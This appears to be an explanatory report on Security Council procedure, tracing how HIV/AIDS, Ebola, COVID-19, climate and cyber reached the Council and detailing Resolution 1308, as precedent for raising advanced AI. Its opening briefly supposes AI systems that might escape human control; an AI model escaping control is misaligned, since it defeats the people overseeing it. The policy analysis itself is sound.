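# How new threats reach the UN Security Council: HIV/AIDS, Ebola, COVID-19, climate and cyber as precedents for advanced AI

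## What the Security Council can do about a new kind of threat

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members and the main responsibility for international peace and security. Its founders had war between states in mind, but since 2000 governments have also asked it to deal with HIV/AIDS, Ebola, COVID-19, climate change and cyberattacks. Those five efforts are the closest precedents for a government that wants the Council to act on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors, including systems that might escape human control. Rules that date from 1945, and the habits diplomats have developed around them, determine how far any such effort can go.

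### Members, powers and votes

Five states sit on the Council permanently: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and no elected member can serve two terms in a row. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, all members give the Council "primary responsibility" for keeping the peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Assembly can also discuss peace and security, but it can only make recommendations. Under Article 12, it cannot make even those on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them.

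The main attraction of the Council is Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which members agree "to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. A government can decline to sign a treaty, but it must carry out a binding Council decision even if it was not on the Council when the decision was made.

To adopt a resolution, the Council needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. Procedural decisions, such as adopting an agenda, also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", but in practice members treat a permanent member's abstention or absence as concurrence, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by Security Council Report, an independent organization in New York that follows the Council's work. A permanent member with doubts can therefore let a resolution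 pass without endorsing it.

Elected members have more power than the veto's reputation suggests. The permanent five need at least four elected members to pass anything, and any seven members can stop a resolution by withholding their votes. Still, the veto is the main concern for anyone drafting a resolution. By the end of March 2019 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 141 vetoes and the United States 85, while France and the United Kingdom had cast none since 1989. Those counts leave out the drafts that sponsors never put forward because they expected a veto.

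### Two thresholds of seriousness

The Charter has a lower and a higher threshold, and the choice between them shapes most of the bargaining over wording.

The lower threshold is a dispute or situation "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase from Articles 33 and 34, which open the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, Chapter VI. Under this chapter the Council mostly makes recommendations. It can call on the parties to negotiate or accept mediation, recommend a procedure, or propose terms. It can also investigate, and this power is broader than the others because Article 34 covers any situation that "might lead to international friction". The Council explicitly used Article 34 in 1946 to set up an inquiry into incidents on the Greek frontier. Security Council Report also counts the Council's 2013 request for an inquiry into abuses in the Central African Republic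 as an implicit use of the article.

Chapter VI was plainly written for disputes between identifiable parties. A virus cannot be a party to a dispute or take part in arbitration, so subjects like this fall under the chapter only because it also uses the word "situation".

The higher threshold is a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII. (Article 39 also covers breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, but the Council's options are the same whichever label it picks.) When the Council makes a threat determination, that is, when it states that something is a threat to the peace, it can then do any of the following:

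- call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to stop things getting worse (Article 40);
- order measures short of force, including a full or partial cut in trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41);
- authorize military force if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42).

A state also cannot use domestic jurisdiction as a defense against Chapter VII enforcement measures. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts those measures.

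Article 39, which lawyers call the "gateway provision", gives the Council wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The legal scholar Gary Wilson, in *Collective Security, 'Threats to the Peace', and the Ebola Outbreak*, points out that the Council can make this determination without an armed attack, a military threat or even a dispute. He describes the judgment as essentially political, with legal limits that would matter only in extreme cases. The Council has found threats to the peace in civil wars, human rights abuses, the overthrow of elected governments and terrorism.

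Even when the Council finds a threat to international peace and security, which is the higher threshold, it does not have to order anything. In September 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) gives the full text, which has thirteen numbered paragraphs. In them the Council encourages, calls on, urges and requests, but the only thing it "decides" is to remain seized of the matter, which means keeping the subject on its list.

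Drafters can also choose wording that meets neither threshold. In its resolution on HIV/AIDS, the UN Security Council (2000) warned that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". That sentence contains neither "likely to endanger" nor "threat to the peace", and it attaches no legal consequence to the risk.

The line between Chapter VI and Chapter VII is less clear in practice than in the Charter. The Council does not have to name the article it is using, and it named none in its resolutions on HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19. The COVID-19 resolution called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is almost word for word the language of Chapter VI. Ilja Richard Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, therefore classes the resolution as a Chapter VI recommendation, and he considers the missing threat determination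 a weakness. He takes Chapter VI to cover potential threats and Chapter VII to cover ongoing crises. But the same resolution "demands" a general ceasefire in all situations on the Council's agenda, which closely resembles a provisional measure under Article 40, part of Chapter VII. Either classification is defensible, and the ambiguity probably helped make the text acceptable.

Permanent members can still veto a resolution that relies on the lower threshold. Pavone argues that they can veto decisions but not recommendations, so the United States could not have blocked a mention of the World Health Organization in the COVID-19 resolution. This seems to be wrong. Article 27 distinguishes between "procedural matters" and "all other matters", not between decisions and recommendations, and a recommendation about a pandemic is hardly procedural. Practice also supports this reading, since Russia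 vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in 2014. Sponsors may win over a reluctant permanent member by softening their wording, but that member can still veto the resolution.

Article 26 also gives the Council a power that bears on new technologies, making it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. The Council tried to use this power in 1947 by creating a commission on conventional weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about whether arms cuts or collective security should come first, the Soviet Union walked out in 1950, and the Council dissolved the commission in 1952. According to Security Council Report, there has been little attempt to revive the article since.

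### What the Council can issue, from weakest to strongest

The press statement ranks lowest among the Council's responses. All fifteen members have to agree to it, and the Council president releases it to the media, but it does not count as a Council decision. Members use it when they want to react quickly, for instance after a terrorist attack, though they have spent weeks negotiating press statements on sensitive subjects. They can also use it on subjects outside the Council's agenda.

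A presidential statement ranks higher. It also needs the agreement of all fifteen members, but the Council adopts it at a formal meeting and it counts as a decision. A glossary from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs puts presidential notes and letters on the same level.

Resolutions rank highest. They can make recommendations or bind states, and a single resolution often does both. The verb is the usual guide, since states must comply with what the Council "decides", while "calls upon" signals a recommendation. But in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that determining whether a resolution is binding requires examining its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances.

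Commentators disagree about whether the verb "demands" makes a Council text binding. Pavone takes its use in the COVID-19 resolution as evidence that the resolution is only a recommendation. *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (Sievers and Daws, 2016) uses the same verb as its marker of mandatory language. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws wrote a standard manual on Council procedure, so their reading carries some weight, but a government that did not want to comply could still find legal support for its position.

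They also argue that the legal effect of a Council decision depends on its content, so its format creates no legal hierarchy. The Charter never uses the word "resolution" for the Council's decisions. One of their examples is a presidential statement of January 2015 in which the Council demanded that the armed group Boko Haram cease hostilities and disarm. The ranking persists because governments widely believe that a resolution carries more weight. Council members therefore put most of their mandatory provisions into resolutions, which reinforces the belief.

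A resolution can be easier to get than a statement, even though it carries more weight. Any one of the fifteen members can block a press statement or a presidential statement, but once a resolution has nine votes, only a permanent member can block it. In December 2021 India, then an elected member, voted against a draft resolution on climate change. India's opposition alone would have been enough to block a presidential statement, but the resolution failed only because Russia vetoed it.

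### Why governments want the word "threat"

Securitization theory is the best-known explanation of why anyone fights over the word "threat" when a threat determination may lead only to encouragement. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of the "Copenhagen School", set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

They claim that an issue becomes a security issue through what people say about it and how others respond. A speaker, whom they call the securitizing actor, presents something as an existential threat to a "referent object", meaning a thing that people value, such as a state, a population or a way of life. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the speaker has room to take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* describes the presentation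 alone as only a "securitizing move", and the issue as securitized once the audience accepts the claim.

The idea draws on the philosophy of language, where a speech act is an utterance that does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, repeats the 1998 book's examples of placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. On this view, calling Ebola a threat to the peace is both a description and a request to treat it differently from other diseases.

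Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions in the theory and argues that its central concepts are often too vague. In many settings it is hard to say who the audience is or when it has agreed. This problem nearly disappears at the Security Council, because the audience has fifteen members and their votes are on record.

Unlike an audience of voters or newspaper readers, who can at most give a speaker permission to act, the Council can take exceptional measures itself. When its members accept that something is a threat, they therefore expand their own authority. According to an analysis from Columbia SIPA, Columbia University's school of international affairs, states outside the Council can be expected to resist moving a subject into it, because they would lose influence over that subject. The analysis also suggests that Council members, above all the permanent five, can be expected to hesitate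 unless many other states back the move, because they worry about seeming to overreach.

The record fits the second half of that argument better than the first. The American delegate told the Council that 130 states had co-sponsored the Ebola resolution, so at least 115 of them had no seat on the Council. The climate draft had 113 co-sponsors, so at least 98 states without a seat were willing to see the Council take on the subject. Some states do fear losing influence, and 80 did not co-sponsor the climate draft, but states outside the Council do not share that fear as a group. Broad support was still not enough to pass the climate draft in 2021, because one permanent member can veto a resolution however many states support it.

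When the Council determines that something is a threat, it is also addressing the other 178 UN members, along with aid agencies, companies and finance ministries. A government may want the Council to use the word "threat" for its effect on this wider audience, even when it expects no sanctions or troops.

### The summit statement of 1992

The Council had described non-military problems as threats well before it took up HIV/AIDS. On 31 January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, it met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. The British prime minister, John Major, chaired the meeting, and the speakers included George Bush, Boris Yeltsin, François Mitterrand and Li Peng. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), document S/23500, contains the statement the members agreed on.

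In the statement, the Council's members said that the absence of war between states does not by itself ensure peace and security, and that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability "have become threats to peace and security". Anyone who wants the Council to take up a new subject can quote that passage as the agreed position of all fifteen members.

The next sentence is less helpful to them, because in it the members gave the job of solving these problems to the "United Nations membership as a whole", working through "the appropriate bodies", rather than to the Council. A page later, they also called the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security, but there they committed themselves to preventing the spread of the related technology and to taking "appropriate action". The passage on weapons is also hard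 to reconcile with the idea that a "threat" must be a crisis already under way, since proliferation is largely a future danger.

The summit's agenda item was "The responsibility of the Security Council in the maintenance of international peace and security". Eight years later the Council put its HIV/AIDS resolution under the same heading.

### The five episodes at a glance

In the climate row below, the draft's wording comes from Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021), published two days before the vote, and the result comes from Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021). Members voted on the COVID-19 resolution by mail, according to the voting record attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2532 (2020)* (2020). The cybersecurity entry is an open debate, a formal meeting at which states outside the Council may also speak.

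| Subject | Date | Form of outcome | Key words | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 17 July 2000 | Resolution 1308; recommends | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | Unanimous |
| Ebola | 18 September 2014 | Resolution 2177; threat determination, but only recommends | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Unanimous |
| COVID-19 | 1 July 2020 | Resolution 2532; demands a ceasefire, binding force open to dispute | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Unanimous |
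| Cybersecurity | 29 June 2021 | Open debate; no agreed text | None | None |
| Climate change | 13 December 2021 | Draft resolution; failed on Russia's veto | "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability" | 12 for, 2 against (India, Russia), 1 abstention (China) |

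## Procedures for putting a new subject before the Council

A government that wants the Council to take up a new subject has seven main routes. The informal routes need almost nobody's consent but produce nothing binding. Adding a new agenda item needs nine votes and allows the Council to issue any type of outcome available to it.

The Council's written guidance consists of its provisional rules of procedure, which it adopted in 1946 and last amended in 1982, and a note on working methods known as Note 507, whose current version dates from December 2024. Although the rules are called provisional, the Council follows the main ones in full, including the one on adopting an agenda. The rules apply only to formal meetings, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website where Sievers and Daws update their manual, so informal meetings run on the note and on custom.

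| Route | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Record | Can non-members speak? | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any other business" | Any Council member; UN officials can ask | In practice, no one | None public | Only UN officials | Agreed remarks or a press statement |
| Arria-formula meeting | Any Council member | No one, but members can stay away | No official record; often a webcast | Yes, if the host invites them | No formal outcome |
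| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members, through the president | Probably a determined objector | None | Yes, if invited | No formal outcome |
| Signature event | The month's president | Seven members, in a vote on the agenda | Word for word | Yes, in an open debate | A statement or resolution, if members negotiate one |
| Article 35 letter | Any UN member | No one can stop the letter; the president can stall the meeting | The letter circulates | The sender can ask to | A meeting |
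| Article 99 letter | The Secretary-General | As above | The letter circulates | By invitation | A meeting |
| New agenda item | Any Council member | Seven members, in a vote on the agenda | Word for word, if the meeting is public | By invitation | Any formal outcome |

### Informal meetings

A Council member can raise almost any subject in closed consultations under "other matters", which diplomats call "any other business" and which is always on the agenda for these consultations. Under Note 507, members should give a day's notice where possible. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2016) counted 56 substantive discussions under this item in 2015, more than double the 2014 figure. Some were about countries that were not on the Council's agenda, such as Burkina Faso, Guinea and Nepal. UN officials had asked for more than 20 of the briefings held under this item in two years.

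The topics are not listed publicly, so this is a low-risk way to test how other members react to an idea. But members also use it to embarrass each other. Consultations in general are less frank than they sound, and Security Council Report (2025) describes a long-standing complaint that members mostly repeat their public positions from a script.

An Arria-formula meeting lets Council members hear from people who could not easily address them otherwise. It is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 invited his colleagues to meet a Bosnian Croat priest over coffee in the delegates' lounge because no existing format allowed the priest to brief them privately. The host picks the subject and speakers and invites the other fourteen members, usually with a short background paper, but does not need their agreement. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* quotes a background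 note in which UN officials state that these gatherings "do not constitute an activity of the Council".

Arria-formula meetings can still lead to formal action. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2020) gives several examples. Poland hosted a meeting on people with disabilities in armed conflict in December 2018, and the Council adopted a resolution on the subject the following June. Senegal held one on water in April 2016 and followed it with an open debate during its presidency that November. Members also used the format for climate change in February 2013, when they could not agree on a formal meeting, and governments later used it to raise cybersecurity. These examples are selected successes. Members held 22 Arria-formula meetings in 2019 alone, and most presumably led to no formal action.

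Arria-formula meetings were almost always confidential until 2012, but most are now open and webcast (Sievers and Daws, *After several years of drift, is it time to rethink the "Arria-formula"*, 2019). Sievers and Daws argue that speakers from conflict zones are more careful in public and that members find it harder to reconcile their views in front of an audience. PassBlue's *Does the UN Security Council Have an Arria-Formula Problem?* (2021) reported that the meetings had multiplied and become more political during the pandemic, and that Russia's heavy use of them worried Western members. An open meeting is still better for a host who mainly wants publicity, but a closed one is probably better for persuading a skeptical permanent member.

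The informal interactive dialogue is closed and more official. Council members first used it in February 2009, when the African Union and the Arab League wanted to discuss the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president and some members opposed a formal meeting. Later that year they used it for Sri Lanka, which was not on the agenda. The Council president chairs the dialogue and all fifteen members attend, so one determined objector can probably prevent it, although no rule provides for a veto. According to Security Council Report, these meetings tend to deal with specific situations and the states or organizations directly concerned, so the format is a poor fit for a general subject unless a particular incident raises it.

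### The presidency and its signature event

Each member holds the Council presidency for one month, in English alphabetical order. A full rotation takes fifteen months, so an elected member presides once or twice in its two-year term and can plan for it well in advance. Most presidents use the month to hold a signature event, a meeting on a subject of their choice, often with a minister or head of government in the chair. Before the meeting, the president circulates a concept note that explains the subject and suggests questions for speakers.

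Denmark's open debate on working methods in August 2026 shows the usual pattern. Denmark and Pakistan circulated a concept paper as a Council document. At the meeting, the president invited 49 states to take part under Rule 37, which covers UN members that are not on the Council (transcript in United Nations, *Open debate of the Security Council*, 2026). She also invited the head of Security Council Report under Rule 39, which covers UN officials and outside experts.

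An opponent can try to keep the event off the programme of work that members agree on each month. This usually does no more than delay the event. In September 2018 members could not agree on the programme because the United States, then Council president, wanted a meeting on Nicaragua. It circulated an "unofficial calendar" instead, and the meeting took place the next day. The programme does not bind the Council, and members often add meetings during the month.

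An open debate produces no decision unless members negotiate one separately. Note 507 lets them adopt a text after the debate so that it can reflect what speakers said. A president who wants a presidential statement may not get one. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast* (2026) counted only eight such statements in 2025, compared with an average of 22 a year from 2011 to 2020.

The president also has to hold the event under an agenda item, and using a broad existing one avoids the need to create another. Somalia, for example, planned a January 2026 debate on international law under an existing item on the rule of law. The broader item "Maintenance of international peace and security" covers the Council's whole job, so a president can add almost any subject to it as a subtitle. *Procedural vote blocks briefing in formal Council meeting on human rights* (Sievers and Daws, 2018) calls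 such headings "umbrella" items and explains that they help when a more specific title would be politically sensitive.

A subject raised under an umbrella heading gets no entry of its own on the Council's list, so the next government to raise it can cite a past meeting but not an established item. The heading also does not stop a member from demanding a vote on whether to hold the meeting.

### Letters from states and the Secretary-General

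Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member can bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction, to the Council's attention. States use this route most often. The Secretary-General must circulate the letter to all Council members immediately, and under Rule 3 the president "shall call a meeting". In practice the president consults the other members first and might not call one if they disagree. A state without a seat can therefore get its letter to the Council, but it needs a Council member's support to get much further. If the Council invites the state to speak, it can submit a draft resolution, but the Council votes on the draft only if a Council member asks.

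The General Assembly can also call the Council's attention to a situation, under Article 11.

Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The word "matter" suits a disease or a technology better than "dispute" does. Secretaries-General have rarely invoked the article, but they did so over the Congo in 1960 and the occupation of the US embassy in Iran in 1979. Invoking it can get the Council to meet, but it does not change how members vote. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire.

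New subjects are often brought to the Council's attention without a formal letter. From November 2010 through 2012, UN officials gave Council members regular "horizon-scanning" briefings on emerging problems. In the August 2026 debate, Shamala Kandiah Thompson of Security Council Report proposed that the Secretary-General regularly brief members on emerging risks in informal meetings, and that UN reports include a section on early warning.

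### Adopting an agenda and joining the list

UN officials draw up a provisional agenda for each formal meeting, and the president approves it. Under Rules 6, 7 and 10, the agenda can include only unfinished or postponed business and matters that a state, a UN organ or the Secretary-General has raised in a communication, so a new item usually begins with a letter. The UN Security Council's *Provisional agenda for the 5526th meeting of the Security Council* (2006) lists two items, "Adoption of the agenda" and "The situation in Myanmar", and refers to a letter from the United States under the second. Members normally get three days' notice, but the rules allow less in urgent cases. The American letter, the agenda and the meeting all had the same date.

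Under Rule 9, the Council begins every formal meeting by adopting its agenda. If a member objects and the members cannot settle the matter among themselves, they hold a procedural vote. Otherwise, the Council adopts the agenda without a vote.

Once the Council adopts an item at a formal meeting, it is "seized" of the matter, and the item goes on a public list that the Secretary-General updates every week. If the Council holds no formal meeting on an item for three calendar years, the item comes off the list the following March. Any UN member, with or without a Council seat, can keep it there for another year by writing to the president before the end of February. The Council can still return to a subject after its item has been removed.

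Being on the list does not guarantee much activity. Myanmar went on the list in 2006, but from 2014 until at least early 2016 Council members discussed the country only under "any other business", largely because China preferred it that way.

### Counting a procedural vote

No member can veto an agenda. It needs only nine votes to be adopted, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

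The table compares three contested agendas that passed with one that failed. The Myanmar figures come from the United Nations' *Security Council, in procedural action, votes to include human rights situation* (2006), those for North Korea from Security Council Report's *S/PV.7353*, and those for Syria from Sievers and Daws.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
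| Myanmar, 15 September 2006 | 10 | 4 (China, Congo, Qatar, Russia) | 1 (Tanzania) | 1 to spare |
| North Korea, 22 December 2014 | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 (Chad, Nigeria) | 2 to spare |
| Syria, 19 March 2018 | 8 | 4 (Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan, Russia) | 3 (Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia) | 1 short |
| Ukraine, 31 January 2022 | 10 | 2 (China, Russia) | 3 (Gabon, India, Kenya) | 1 to spare |

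China and Russia voted against all four agendas, and three passed anyway.

In the Myanmar case, the American ambassador, John Bolton, wrote that the situation was likely to endanger international peace and security, which is the lower of the Charter's two thresholds. According to UN News' *Divided UN Security Council agrees to focus on situation in Myanmar* (2006), China's ambassador replied that neither Myanmar's neighbors nor most Asian countries saw it as a threat. The United States won the vote to open the discussion, which required only nine votes, but in January 2007 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar.

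The sponsors of the North Korea meeting prepared more thoroughly. The Council had dealt with the country's weapons programs since 2006, but some members wanted it to discuss human rights there too. In April 2014 members held an Arria-formula meeting with a UN commission of inquiry on North Korea. The sponsors later wrote to request a formal meeting. On 18 December, before that meeting took place, the General Assembly voted 116 to 20, with 53 abstentions, to send the commission's report to the Council. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the meeting was held eleven working days after the request, and some members remarked on the delay. The Assembly's vote may have helped the sponsors, but there is no proof that it persuaded any Council member.

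In January 2022, the United States asked for a public meeting about Russian troops near Ukraine's border, and Russia forced a vote on whether to hold it. The meeting went ahead, 24 days before Russia invaded.

The vote on Syria shows that abstentions can block a meeting. Seven members wanted the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council under the umbrella item "The situation in the Middle East". Russia and China argued that human rights were the business of other UN bodies. Any one of the three African abstainers could have let the meeting go ahead by voting yes. Organizers then arranged an Arria-formula meeting on the spot, and the human rights chief gave his briefing there.

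In that case the Council refused to discuss one aspect of a conflict that it met about often. It has rarely refused to discuss a whole subject. Sievers and Daws list Tunisia in 1952, Morocco in 1953, Algeria in 1956 and a Cuban complaint against the United States in 1962, and no later cases. Sponsors who could not find nine votes probably never asked for a meeting, so the true number of failed attempts is higher.

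### From first draft to vote

The penholder is the Council member that drafts a text and leads the negotiations. Since about 2010, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have been the penholders on most country situations. According to Security Council Report, they agree on a text among themselves, negotiate it with China and Russia, and only then show it to the elected members, often close to the vote.

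A new subject has no established penholder, so elected members have a chance to lead the drafting of resolutions on it. Note 507 allows any member to do this on any subject. Guyana and Sierra Leone wrote a resolution on young people and peace that the Council adopted unanimously in December 2025. That year, all ten elected members jointly drafted two resolutions on Gaza. The United States vetoed both, although the other fourteen members voted for them.

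A text usually goes through these steps:

1. The penholder circulates a first full version, the "zero draft". Note 507 encourages at least one round of talks with all fifteen members, unless the text is only a technical renewal.
2. After revisions, the penholder puts the draft under a silence procedure: it sets a deadline, normally at least 24 hours away, and treats silence as agreement. A member that objects "breaks silence", and talks usually resume.
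3. The sponsor asks UN officials to put the draft "in blue". The phrase comes from the ink they used in the 1960s, and it means that the sponsor has formally submitted the text. A sponsor can do this even when talks have failed.
4. The Council votes, usually at least 24 hours later. In April 2018 it voted on a Russian draft on the day Russia circulated it.

The sponsor can withdraw the draft at any point before the vote. Other members can propose amendments, which the Council votes on before the draft itself. Each amendment needs nine votes and can be vetoed. In February 2025, Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American draft on Ukraine.

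States can also co-sponsor a draft, including states without a Council seat if the drafters invite them. Co-sponsoring does not give a state a vote, but wide co-sponsorship shows how isolated an opponent is. That may make a veto more embarrassing, though it did not prevent one on climate change in 2021.

### Where opponents can block

How far a proposal gets depends on who opposes it:

- A state outside the Council cannot block anything itself. It can lobby members and speak against the idea in an open debate.
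- One elected member can delay the monthly programme and block a press or presidential statement, but it has only one vote against an agenda item or a resolution.
- A permanent member can also veto a resolution or an amendment, but it has no such power over an agenda or an Arria-formula meeting.
- Seven members can defeat an agenda or a resolution just by abstaining, so sponsors should spend their time on undecided elected members before they ask for a vote.
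- The president can stall a request for a meeting, but the job passes to another member at the end of the month.

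## Tying a new threat to existing Council work: HIV/AIDS in 2000

In January 2000 Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, got the Security Council to hold its first meeting on a health issue, the danger AIDS posed to whole African societies. Two permanent members did not speak at the meeting, but both voted for a resolution on AIDS that July. By then the subject had narrowed to AIDS among UN peacekeepers, whom the Council was already sending abroad.

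### The meeting of 10 January 2000

In *Battling the AIDS Pandemic*, Holbrooke (2000) traced his interest in HIV/AIDS to a 1992 visit to Cambodia. He was a private citizen then, but he was so alarmed to hear about UN troops catching and spreading HIV that he wrote to the heads of the mission. A later trip to Africa added to his concern. According to The Village Voice's *A New Kind of Crisis*, he met six HIV-positive Namibian women who came in a covered van because they would have lost their jobs if anyone had seen them.

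The United States held the Council presidency in January 2000. Holbrooke made it a "Month of Africa" and gave AIDS the first session. This took some preparation, and Russia and China were among the members he worried about most. He later said that at the start of the month it was unsettled whether the Council could discuss AIDS in its chamber. He placed the session under an existing agenda item, "The situation in Africa", with the subtitle "The impact of AIDS on peace and security in Africa", to avoid creating a separate item.

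Vice-President Al Gore chaired the debate in the morning and told the Council that it needed a wider definition of security that also covered the environment, drugs, corruption, terror and new pandemics. More than 40 speakers followed over seven hours, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000).

Secretary-General Kofi Annan's basic argument was that AIDS threatened political stability by causing social and economic crises. The disease had killed about ten times as many Africans in 1999 as armed conflict had. It was overwhelming health services, killing teachers and leaving millions of orphans. Conflict in turn helped the virus spread, because it disrupted clinics and schools and moved soldiers and refugees around.

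Jamaica's ambassador, Patricia Durrant, described in more detail how the disease could lead to war. She said it lowers incomes, poverty leads to unrest, orphans become recruits for armed groups, and internal conflicts cross borders. Canada's delegate said African defense ministries were reporting that 20 to 40 percent of their soldiers had HIV, so armies would lose commanders and have fewer trained troops to offer for peacekeeping.

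Russia and China were both represented at the meeting, but neither spoke. The other thirteen members all did. This is clear from the UN Security Council's *Security Council 4087th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000), the verbatim record of the afternoon, and the UN's list of the morning's speakers, although some accounts of the day mention only Russia as staying silent. The record gives no reason, but Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony* reported that the two had "pointedly refused to join in" because they thought the Council was the wrong forum.

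Holbrooke held a debate without asking the Council to agree to anything. When Libya's delegate referred to the resolution he expected the Council to adopt, Holbrooke, who had taken over the chair, told him there would be neither a resolution nor a presidential statement. He may well have chosen a debate because China and Russia only had to tolerate it, whereas a presidential statement would have needed their consent.

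Other governments voiced the doubts that China and Russia kept to themselves. Cuba's delegate called AIDS in Africa a problem "of underdevelopment, not of security". Namibia had a severe epidemic and a seat on the Council. Its health minister, Libertine Amathila, said AIDS was outside the Council's purview, though she welcomed the meeting and thought the Council could help by ending wars. Indonesia's ambassador, Makarim Wibisono, found the link between AIDS and security credible but said there had been little direct study of it.

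The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, thought that holding the meeting was most of the day's achievement and asked what would come next. Peter Piot, head of the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), responded with six commitments, including one to produce a plan within two months for dealing with AIDS in emergencies and in the uniformed services.

### From African societies to peacekeepers

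Several speakers in January had already suggested a narrower subject. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, asked what the Council itself could usefully do and suggested that it concentrate on armed forces. Durrant wanted the Council to take account of AIDS in peacekeeping mandates and in preparing peacekeepers.

Over the next six months, the Council kept the military questions while other UN bodies took up the broader ones. On 31 January Holbrooke wrote to the presidents of the General Assembly and of the Economic and Social Council, which handles the UN's development work. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 31 January 2000 from the President of the Security Council* (2000) listed the impact of HIV/AIDS on peacekeeping, development and stability among the themes of the January debate. The United Nations' *Provisional summary record of the 4th meeting* (2000) shows that the Economic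 and Social Council took up the development questions on 28 February, in a meeting chaired by Wibisono.

This division of labor was an answer to any objection that the Council was taking over other bodies' work. On 20 March, the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, in which the countries that supply troops have a lot of influence, affirmed that training for peacekeepers should cover HIV prevention. Holbrooke could now also present the subject as one that troop contributors already accepted.

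Progress was still slow. In March, he recalled, the Americans were unsure whether they could get even a phrase about AIDS into the preamble of a resolution. In May a working group of UN and other aid agencies endorsed an action plan that covered peacekeepers and other uniformed services, and in June UNAIDS set up a unit to carry it out. On 11 July the Council consulted troop contributors about the American draft, early enough for their views to affect the text. Canada's delegate called the consultation a model for future resolutions.

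Jamaica's foreign minister, Paul Robertson, chaired the Council's meeting on 17 July. The agenda item no longer mentioned Africa. It was now "HIV/AIDS and international peacekeeping operations", under the heading of the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The International AIDS Conference in Durban, South Africa, had ended three days earlier, so the subject was in the news.

In his speech, Holbrooke told members worried about sovereignty that the draft "in no way infringes" on the authority of states, and that the UN could not make governments test their troops against their will. He also argued for Council action more bluntly than the draft did, saying that without training and prevention, peacekeepers might be spreading the virus themselves.

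The vote was 15 to 0, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council 4172nd meeting* (2000). China and Russia voted in favor but again did not speak, so it is hard to prove what changed their position. The narrower subject is the most likely explanation. A government that thought AIDS was outside the Council's remit could still accept that the Council should deal with the health of UN troops.

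Some delegations disliked the narrower subject for opposite reasons. Indonesia's delegate asked whether HIV and peacekeeping were "genuinely interrelated, or are they meant to be interrelated?" Bangladesh, a major troop contributor, wanted the operative part to deal more with the effects on society at large. The bargain certainly left most people with HIV outside the resolution's main subject. France's delegate put the number of people living with the virus at 34.3 million, while UN peacekeepers numbered in the tens of thousands.

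### Resolution 1308, clause by clause

Resolution 1308 has fifteen preambular paragraphs and six operative ones. The drafters put most of what members had said in January about societies and stability into the preamble, and hedged it. The Council "recognizes" that AIDS "can have" a uniquely devastating impact on society. Malawi's delegate, who saw the text on the morning of the vote, said he would have written "has had". The Council also refers to the pandemic's "possible growing impact" on social instability. In the sentence that comes closest to calling AIDS a security threat, the Council states only that the pandemic "may" pose a risk "if unchecked".

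The Council also uses the preamble to protect the mandates of other UN bodies. It emphasizes the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council first, and mentions its own responsibility for peace and security only in the last line.

The operative paragraphs are all about peacekeepers, except the sixth:

| Paragraph | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in particular | Concern about possible damage to the health of peacekeeping personnel |
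| 2 | "All interested" states | Encouragement to consider long-term strategies for education, prevention, voluntary and confidential testing and counselling, and treatment for the personnel they send |
| 3 | The Secretary-General | A request for more training on preventing the spread of HIV, before and during deployment |
| 4 | Interested states | Encouragement to cooperate with each other on the same policies |
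| 5 | UNAIDS | Encouragement to develop its country profiles, with interested states, so that they cover best practices and national policies |
| 6 | UN bodies, states, industry and others | "Keen interest" in further discussion of prevention and of access to treatment and care |

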